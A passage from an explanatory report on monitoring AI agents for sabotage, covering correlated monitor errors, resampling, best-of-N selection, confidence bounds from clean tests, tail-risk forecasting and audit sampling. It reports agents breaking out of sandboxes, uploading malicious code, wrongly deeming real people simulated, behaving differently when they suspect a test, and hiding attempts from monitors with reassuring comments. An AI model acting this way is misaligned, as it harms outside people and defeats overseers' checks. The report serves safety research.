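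If these correlations carried over to monitors, an operator whose monitor misses 2% of attempts could reduce the joint miss rate to 1.1% by adding a second monitor that also misses 2%, with a correlation of 0.56. A much worse monitor that misses 34% of attempts, about the error rate of the small judges, would achieve the same joint rate if the correlation were 0.07, because its misses would be less closely linked to the first monitor's. The worse monitor would probably also raise a great many false alarms, so this result supports choosing a second monitor that makes different mistakes from the first, but is a poor reason to choose an inaccurate one.

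Larger panels bring diminishing returns. Statisticians sometimes count n votes with correlation ρ as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. By this measure, Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges were worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors are debatable, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

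An effective number of votes can't be used as the exponent in the product rule. It describes how uncertain an average is, whereas the chance that every monitor misses the same rare attempt depends on their worst shared blind spot.

Voting studies can also make redundancy look less useful than it would be for monitors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and the majority vote of 15 models was 84% accurate, against 90.5% for the best model alone. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and an operator who acts on any single flag needs only one monitor to notice sabotage. That operator would also have to investigate every monitor's false alarms, and a model is more likely to answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck than to judge a long record of an agent's work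 correctly by luck.

A panel of similar models cannot reveal a blind spot that they all share. The operator needs a check that does not depend on flags, such as an audit of randomly chosen episodes.

### Drawing an action more than once

Instead of adding monitors, an operator can use resampling, which means generating the agent's next action several times and comparing the results before running any of them. The results can differ, even with the same instructions and history, because language models choose their output partly at random.

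Suppose the agent makes an attempt in 10% of draws, independently each time. With three draws, all are clean 72.9% of the time, all three contain an attempt 0.1% of the time, and the draws are mixed the other 27%. When they are mixed, the operator can notice that they disagree. If the operator ran whatever most of the draws agreed on, an attempt would run 2.8% of the time, down from 10%. Running one of the three at random would leave the figure at 10%, because the benefit comes only from comparing the draws.

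Now suppose that the task itself triggers the attempt. In one task out of ten, something in the instructions or files leads the agent to make the attempt on every draw, and in the other nine it never does. The attempt rate is still 10%, but all three draws now contain an attempt 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as before. The draws are never mixed, so comparing them can't reveal an attempt.

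The calculation is the same as for blind spots. If p is the chance of an attempt on a given task, the average probability that three draws all contain one is E[p³], which ranges from 0.1% to 10% here even though the average of p stays the same. An operator therefore can't tell from the overall attempt rate whether resampling will work. After catching an attempt, the operator can check whether resampling would have helped at that point by going back to it and drawing the action another twenty times. If all twenty contain the attempt, resampling would have been useless there.

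Language models repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives again, with the same meaning but not necessarily the same wording, in all 15 further random samples. An operator who took agreement between samples as a sign of correctness would accept every such error.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting helps with programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three came from the same model, the closest case to resampling, the figure was 27%, and with five it fell to 24%. Asking for the program in a different style made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge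 cases, such as the largest permitted input. These failures were programming errors rather than sabotage attempts, and an agent's forbidden actions could be more random than its bugs. But resampling would work badly against an agent that cheats only in certain circumstances, as an agent with a learned tendency to cheat might well do.

Comparing draws is also difficult. A competent agent can fix a bug in several ways, so two harmless draws may have little in common. A person or a program has to decide which differences matter, and this comparison has its own misses and false alarms.

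Drawing an action three times takes up to three times as much computing as drawing it once, although the draws share a history and the operator can reuse some of the work. The wait roughly triples if the draws run one after another. If they run at the same time, the agent has to wait for the slowest draw and then for the comparison. In a session of 200 actions, drawing every action three times means 400 extra draws. Resampling only the actions that nobody could undo would reduce that to 20 if there were ten of them. Researchers have also studied resampling as a control protocol, a safeguard meant to hold even if the agent is working against it.

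### Choosing among draws by an imperfect score

An operator who samples several possible actions from an agent might have a monitor score each one for suspicion, then run the least suspicious. This is a version of best-of-N sampling, which developers use to improve a model's answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the standard form, in which developers generate N answers, rate them with a reward model (a model that estimates how good an answer is), and keep the highest-rated one.

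A reward model's rating of an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the more answers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the item's value. In AI research it is a form of reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

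A monitor's blind spot can have the same effect. Suppose each draw from an agent has a 10% chance of containing a visible attempt and a 1% chance of containing a hidden one. The monitor rates visible attempts as more suspicious than honest work and hidden ones as less suspicious, perhaps because the agent has added reassuring comments to the code. The operator takes N draws and runs the one with the lowest suspicion score. A visible attempt then runs only if every draw contains one, which has probability 0.1^N, but a hidden attempt runs if any draw contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N.

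| Draws | A visible attempt runs | A hidden attempt runs | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 63% | 63% |

Two draws are the best choice here. From twelve draws on, the operator would have been safer with one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the "hacking threshold", after which harder selection no longer improves the true result. It describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. More draws are therefore not always harmful. They do harm in the example because the monitor rates hidden attempts above honest work. If it gave both the same score and the operator broke ties at random, a hidden attempt would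 run about 1.1% of the time, regardless of the number of draws.

This suggests a less strict rule, under which the operator runs the first draw that the monitor does not flag. But if the task triggers an attempt on every draw and the monitor misses 2% of them independently, the agent has an 18% chance of getting one through in ten draws. Discarding a flagged draw and drawing again is the same as blocking an attempt and letting the agent carry on, so the operator would do better to treat the flagged draw as a catch.

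Using several scorers is safer than using one, but it doesn't remove all the risk. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites earlier work in which groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some errors.

An operator cannot find the turning point from the monitor's scores alone, because the chosen draw's suspicion score keeps falling as the number of draws grows, both before and after that point. The operator also needs cases whose true nature is known from another source. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic for reward hacking in best-of-N selection, likewise requires independent verification against the truth before deployment.

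## Measuring how often agents try and how often monitors miss

If a monitor catches 98 sabotage attempts in a year, the operator doesn't know how many the agent made. A hundred attempts and a miss rate of 2% would give 98 catches on average, but so would 196 attempts and a miss rate of 50%. The expected number of catches is the number of episodes times q(1 − β), where q is the attempt rate per episode and β is the miss rate, so the operator can't separate q from β by counting catches. When catches fall from one year to the next, the agent may be trying less often, or the monitor may be missing more.

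Developers therefore need a separate test for each rate. To measure β, they show the monitor attempts they prepared themselves, so they know the right answer for every record. To measure q, they give the agent test tasks and review what it did. Both kinds of test are small compared with a million episodes a year, and both rates are supposed to be low, so the count is often zero.

### What a clean test can prove

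A monitor that catches all of 300 test attempts may still have a miss rate above zero. Over N independent attempts, the chance of a clean result is (1 − β)^N. The usual way to set an upper limit on β is to find the value at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − β)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − β) = −3.00. For small β, ln(1 − β) is close to −β, so

β ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, if a monitor catches every sabotage attempt in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a miss therefore support a miss rate below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to support one below 1 in 10,000.

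The limit is a 95% confidence bound, meaning that a monitor with a higher miss rate would complete the test without a miss less than 5% of the time. The probability that the miss rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the monitor seemed likely to be before the test. The bound is also not a best guess of the miss rate. Someone who initially thought every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after 300 trials without a miss, put the chance of a miss on the next attempt at 1 in 302.

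The table shows how much risk a clean test leaves open if the agent later makes 100 attempts and a catch has no consequences.

| Test attempts, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least one success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Testing a monitor on as many attempts as the agent later makes gives almost no evidence about whether any of the agent's attempts will succeed. To show that the chance of at least one success is below 5%, the developer needs about 58 times as many test attempts as real ones. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 times as many.

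Ending an agent's access the first time it is caught greatly reduces the number of trials needed to test the monitor. The chance of at least one success then equals the miss rate, so 300 trials without a miss are enough to bound it at 1%. If the operator instead lets the agent continue after each of its 100 attempts, the same bound takes 30,000 trials. For a harm that takes three successes in a row, thirteen trials without a miss would be enough if misses were independent, since they support a miss rate below 21%, and 0.21³ is just under 1%. But thirteen trials can't establish that misses are independent, so it would be reckless to rely on them.

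A test is still useful if the monitor misses one attempt. With one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/N, and with two to about 6.3/N, so 300 trials with one miss still support a rate below 1.6%. But if the developer trains the monitor on the attempt it missed and runs the same test again, the second run will probably have no misses, whether or not the monitor has improved at anything else.

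New test attempts only partly solve this. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on 300 new attempts each. There is a 63% chance that at least one version misses none of them, and the developer will want to deploy that version. The winner's curse applies here too, because picking the version with the best result makes its miss rate look lower than it is.

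The trials also have to be independent. A developer who needs 300 test attempts might write ten and have a model produce thirty variants of each. If the monitor catches either all the variants of an idea or none of them, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the bound on its miss rate is 26% instead of 1%. A monitor that misses 2% of all kinds of attempt would pass such a test 82% of the time, but it would pass a test of 300 different kinds, chosen at random, only 0.2% of the time.

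The rule of three works for attempt rates too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. A test of this kind with 1,000 runs and no sabotage attempts would support an attempt rate below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 attempts in a million episodes.

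Even this bound assumes that all the runs count and that reviewers recognise every attempt. Souly and colleagues found that two of the models often refused to engage with some of the work. Runs in which a model declines the task shouldn't count towards N, because the model has no chance to sabotage it. If reviewers recognise only half of the attempts they read, the bound doubles to 6/N.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

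Recording only that a test found no failures discards most of its information, because a query that nearly went wrong is treated the same as one that was never going to. Jones and colleagues, whose formula for queries with unequal probabilities appeared earlier, use the near misses to forecast outcomes over many more queries than they test.

Each test query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces one harmless answer may have an elicitation probability of zero or of 1 in 1,000, so a developer needs to draw many answers to estimate it. For one exact wording of an answer, the developer can also calculate the probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

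Next they look at the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It serves as a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries estimates Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) only roughly, but a model in use may receive a million queries, and Q(1,000,000) lies far outside the test data.

To get there, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

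ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the theory gives reasons to expect that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a, which Jones and colleagues fit by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion gives a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution whose tail has this shape.

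To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in the scores means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have a probability of about 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, the worst in 100,000 about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%. But a developer who tried 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

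The last step is to forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces a bad output when the model answers each query once. They draw an elicitation probability at random for each query and put these into their formula for unequal probabilities. Most draws come from the test results, and the rare ones beyond the top of the test set come from the fitted line. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad output.

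In most of their experiments, the unwanted behaviour was giving out dangerous information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and also forecast aggregate risk over as many as 500,000. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The errors below are the average factors by which the forecasts differed from the true values.

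| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

(Jones and colleagues give the errors as powers of ten: 1.7 against 2.4 for the worst query, and 1.3 against 2.5 for aggregate risk.)

Forecasts that are too low do the most damage because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it appears. The baseline produced them about twice as often as the Gumbel-tail method. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low less than half the time, which makes it more cautious than an unbiased method.

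An average error of a factor of 50 is still large, but it seems to come from a minority of very bad forecasts. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so for the average to be 50, the others must have been off by a factor of several thousand. Bigger tests improved accuracy, and when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

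In an experiment closer to sabotage, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They then forecast how many of the prompts would lead the model to choose that option, using only tests in which none had. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it has more freedom.

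The method makes up for missing data by assuming a shape for the tail. Because it fits a line to only ten scores, a different test set can give a quite different forecast. It also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive later. If an agent sabotaged its work only in some circumstance that never arose in the test, its highest test scores would come from unrelated behaviour, and the line fitted to them would not show the risk of sabotage.

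### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

Drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so for most of these forecasts Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed wording. But a model can phrase the same harmful answer in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute. They used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

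They use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then draw answers from the copy. To correct for the alteration, they count each harmful answer x as p(x)/u(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and u(x) is the probability that the altered copy does. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

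Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and the copy gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.001. Five hundred draws from the copy would contain about 50 harmful answers, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing that by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate. Five hundred draws from the original would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

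In one set of experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force sampling estimates with ten to twenty times fewer draws. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws per query.

They also show that testing only one answer per request can mislead. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that anyone can download. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when tested once, but to only 64% over 10,000 samples, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request.

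Angell and colleagues also had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A low probability for one version is therefore a poor guide to the others. Taken together, though, the estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests gave a good forecast of the worst-case risk among the other 70%.

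For agents, the method is still some way from practical use. It needs access to the model's parameters, which the developer has but an outside evaluator often lacks. The judge can be wrong, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge fails to recognise. They tested the method only on single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning first. In principle it extends to longer interactions by multiplying the weights from each turn, but over a session of 200 actions that product could vary so much that a few draws would determine the estimate.

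### How often agents have tried in tests

Some evaluators have directly counted forbidden actions by agents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, but some acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

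| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, the company's own model. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but an episode counts as at most one attempt, so the attempt rate should use the number of runs.

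With only 43 runs, the results would be compatible with a true attempt rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%, even if the runs were independent. The 44 runs with other models had no attempts, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%, but they are weaker evidence about any single model because they were split among five. The runs were also not fully independent. AISI found that one agent had left messages and accounts online that later agents discovered and used, so an attempt in one run could make another more likely.

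All the runs involved the same challenge, so the 21% is closer to the probability of eliciting an attempt on one task than to an average over the many tasks an agent does at work. The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, a configuration the public cannot buy.

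The task also put unusual pressure on the agents. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI would certainly have wanted to stop the actions, but it hadn't told the agents not to use the internet in this way, so it is less clear whether the actions were forbidden. A stricter definition of an attempt would give a lower count.

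Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 used a different denominator, the number of test scenarios. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

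The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. Even with 10,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would often produce a gap that size. The gap between 3.1% and 39% would be clear after a few dozen scenarios per model.

These rates measure how often a model takes an opening that the tester has provided. Ordinary tasks presumably provide one much less often. If one ordinary task in a thousand did, and Mythos 5.2 took 3.1% of those openings, a million ordinary tasks would produce 31 attempts of this kind. But the one in a thousand is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. Anthropic had found four break-ins in the roughly 481 million transcripts it searched, but this doesn't give a usable rate either, because Anthropic says most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

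Tests like these are better for comparing models than for predicting how often one of them will misbehave in real use. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing an agent did could reach a real system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. All three ran without their usual safeguards, so safeguards can't explain the difference. The comparison could still mislead if one model were better than the others at recognising a simulation.

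### When a model recognises a test

Suppose an agent recognises a share v of its test episodes and never makes an attempt in those. Only the other (1 − v)N episodes test anything, so the bound on the attempt rate becomes

3 / ((1 − v)N)

If the agent recognises 90% of 3,000 clean episodes as tests, only the other 300 count as evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper bound on its attempt rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. An agent that recognised every test could pass any number of them and still attempt sabotage at work.

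This could explain part of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5 and left the sandbox 39% of the time when it suspected nothing, but never when it suspected a test. It would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for its overall rate to be 3.1%.

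That is an extreme assumption, and Opus 5.5 gives some reason to doubt it, since its rate was almost the same even though it voiced suspicion of a test less often. This is only weak evidence for better training, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they know someone is evaluating them.

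Suspecting a test can also make an agent more likely to misbehave, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July tests in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

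Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such attempts as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a test. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could make the same mistake during real work. They add that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might accept a false explanation, which would raise the miss rate as well as the attempt rate.

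Tests of monitors have a similar limit. The measured miss rate depends on how the developer prepared the test attempts, and it may be lower than the miss rate for an agent's real sabotage attempts.

### Anthropic's judgement and METR's review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used evidence of this kind to judge the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which it rated "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was an increase from "very low" in its previous report.

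Anthropic bases the judgement on eight claims, four of them about the models. It says the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly, and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. It also says the expected harm is low, both from misalignment it already knows about and from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. These claims mostly mean that attempts at serious harm are rare and would seldom work.

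Two more claims are about safeguards, so they concern the miss rate and what happens after a monitor catches an attempt. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or limited to certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is unknown and pervasive. The last two claims are that the company has considered the right threats and that there is little risk that someone will deliberately build misalignment into a model.

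Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how the current models were trained, and tests of those models' alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so "very unlikely" depends on combining them. Like multiplying the miss rates of several monitors, this overstates the confidence if the arguments share a flaw. For example, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, its tests of the current models are weaker evidence, and its experience with earlier ones may be too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks.

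Jurkovic and colleagues, the METR researchers who reviewed this part of the report, agreed that the risk was probably low but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

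The second objection is serious, because a clean result is weak evidence if a worse model would have produced it too. An agent that attempts sabotage in 1% of episodes would pass a 30-episode test 74% of the time. Suppose someone initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have an attempt rate of zero or 1%. After a clean test, they would still give the 1% rate a 43% chance. An agent with a 1% attempt rate would make about 10,000 attempts in a million episodes.

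METR's own evidence was also limited. Its researchers describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they did not have the wider access that Anthropic later gave outside evaluators. They had no opportunity to measure how often Anthropic's monitors miss an attempt, so the review is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of the miss rate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

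## Spending a limited audit budget

An operator can measure how often a monitor misses real attempts by auditing episodes that the monitor did not flag. In the running example, two of the 998,902 unflagged episodes contain attempts. Audits are slow, so the operator can audit only a small share of these episodes and has to decide how many and which ones.

### How many episodes to audit

Suppose first that reviewers recognise every attempt they read. Out of N episodes, d contain an attempt, and the operator picks n episodes at random. Any one attempt falls outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d fall outside it is roughly

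(1 − n/N)^d

An operator who accepts a chance ε of including no attempt sets this equal to ε. Solving for n gives

n = N(1 − ε^(1/d))

For 10,000 episodes and ε = 5%, the sample sizes are as follows.

| Attempts among 10,000 episodes | Episodes to audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | about 7,760 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 100 | about 295 |

If an agent attempts sabotage only once, the chance of finding the attempt equals the share of episodes that reviewers read, so they need to read 95% of episodes to have a 95% chance of finding it. When there are a hundred attempts, the sample needs to include only one of them for the operator to learn that something is wrong.

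For a given number of attempts, the share of episodes to audit is the same however many episodes there are. Ten attempts among a million episodes would take about 259,000 audits. But if attempts grow in proportion to the number of episodes, the number of audits hardly changes. When there are many attempts, the rule of three puts it at about 3/q, where q is the attempt rate among the episodes under audit. A hundred attempts in 10,000 episodes is a rate of 1%, which would take about 300 audits.

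### The same formula in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. A store can hold hundreds of containers, too many to measure at every inspection, so inspectors measure a sample. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sample size for N containers as N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the accepted chance of missing every falsified container and D is the smallest number of falsified containers that would yield the amount of material that concerns inspectors.

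Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of material each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 8 kg. A thief would have to empty at least four containers, so D is 4. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which here requires measuring 11, 32 or 88 containers. The 20% level can make sense where inspectors return often or where the chance of discovery deters thieves.

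The practice is more than forty years old. The IAEA (1982) devoted a volume of its technical manual to statistics and thanked Avenhaus, whose work on ticket inspection appeared earlier, for extensive help. Jaech, the volume's other main contributor, explained the basis of the sample-size formulas in a separate article, *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode*.

The formula approximates the exact chance of selecting at least one defective item, as Krieger and Burr of the IAEA explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. With perfect measurements, it can overstate the number of audits needed but not understate it, because an inspector never picks the same container twice. For the 10,000 episodes above, the exact calculation would save at most two audits. Other approximations can err in either direction. Wendelberger (2022)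 warns in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* that approximations used in practice can waste an auditor's effort or give false confidence, and provides exact tables.

AI operators can work out d, the number of corrupted items, from the harm they want to prevent. If a corrupt payment change needs three corrupted reviews, d is 3, and the operator has to audit 63% of the reviews to be 95% sure of including at least one of them. For the theft of a model's weights, d is 1, so the operator would have to audit 95% of the model's actions for the same confidence, which makes auditing a hopeless way to look for it. If spoiled experiments matter only once there are a hundred of them, auditing 3% is enough.

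A thief of nuclear material might take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. A sample would then be more likely to include a container with material missing, but inspectors would find each small loss harder to detect. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, deal with this by using a rough instrument on many items and increasingly sensitive ones on fewer. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, had already described a way to choose samples so that the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, however the thief spreads it. An operator of AI agents could similarly have reviewers skim many episodes and reconstruct a few in full, although harm from an agent is harder to add up than kilograms of plutonium.

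### When auditors can miss an attempt too

The IAEA separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of recognising it as defective. For AI agents these are the audit rate a, the share of episodes audited, and the audit sensitivity w, the probability that an audit recognises an attempt it examines. An audit finds any one missed attempt with probability aw, so the chance that it finds at least one of d is

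1 − (1 − aw)^d

A random audit that covers 5% of episodes and recognizes 80% of the sabotage attempts it reviews has a 4% chance of catching any given attempt. If the monitor works as measured and misses two attempts in the year, the audit has only an 8% chance of finding at least one of them. If the monitor misses all 100 of the year's attempts because of a blind spot, a kind of attempt it nearly always misses, that chance is 98%.

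Random audits therefore protect mainly against blind spots. They add very little to a monitor that is as good as its tests suggest, and doubling the audit rate to 10% would raise the 8% only to 15%. But if the tests were wrong, random audits would very likely reveal it, which is why the operator pays for about 50,000 of them a year.

This also lets the operator separate the attempt rate from the miss rate, which a count of catches cannot do. If the monitor caught 98 of 100 attempts, two went unflagged, and the audit will probably find neither. If it caught 98 of 196, the audit finds about four of the 98 unflagged attempts on average and finds none less than 2% of the time. An operator who finds four can divide by the 4% audit rate to estimate that the monitor missed about a hundred.

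A clean audit can overlook many missed attempts. With these numbers, even if there were as many as 73, the audit would still find none of them 5% of the time.

Audits also take time to find anything. If the agent spreads its 100 hidden attempts evenly over the year, the first one the audit finds is on average about the 25th, roughly three months in. Finding it then could save most of the year's experiments from sabotage, but would be too late to stop an agent that needed to succeed only once.

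The 98% figure also depends on each audit independently having an 80% chance of recognising an attempt. Auditors, too, may consistently miss some kinds of attempt. If they always recognise four kinds in five and never recognise the fifth, their sensitivity still averages 80% across kinds. But if 100 attempts are all of a single kind, the chance of finding at least one can't exceed 80%, even if they audit every episode. Auditors that are AI models similar to the monitor may overlook the same kinds of attempt as it does.

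While investigating its own models' break-ins into outside systems, Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reviews finished transcripts, on three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of those by Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. Without that reasoning in the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

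Removing the reasoning from every audit would create a different gap. In the third incident, an internal research model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. The monitor flagged only those statements, so without them it would probably have missed the break-in. An operator might do better to have one reviewer read the whole transcript and another read only the actions and their results.

### The cost of false alarms

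Reviewers also have to check the episodes that the monitor flags, and these should come before random audits. In the running example there are 1,098 flagged episodes a year, about 1,000 false alarms and 98 attempts. If each review takes 20 minutes, one person can get through them in about nine weeks and will find an attempt roughly every four hours. At the same pace, 50,000 random audits would occupy more than eight people for a year. If the monitor misses only two attempts, those eight people would find one attempt about every twelve years.

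The probability that a flagged episode contains an attempt is

q(1 − β) / (q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α)

where α is the false-alarm rate. With q = 0.01%, β = 2% and α = 0.1%, this is 8.9%. A monitor that missed nothing would raise it only to 9.1%. To make half of all flags genuine, the operator would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000, a tenth of its present level.

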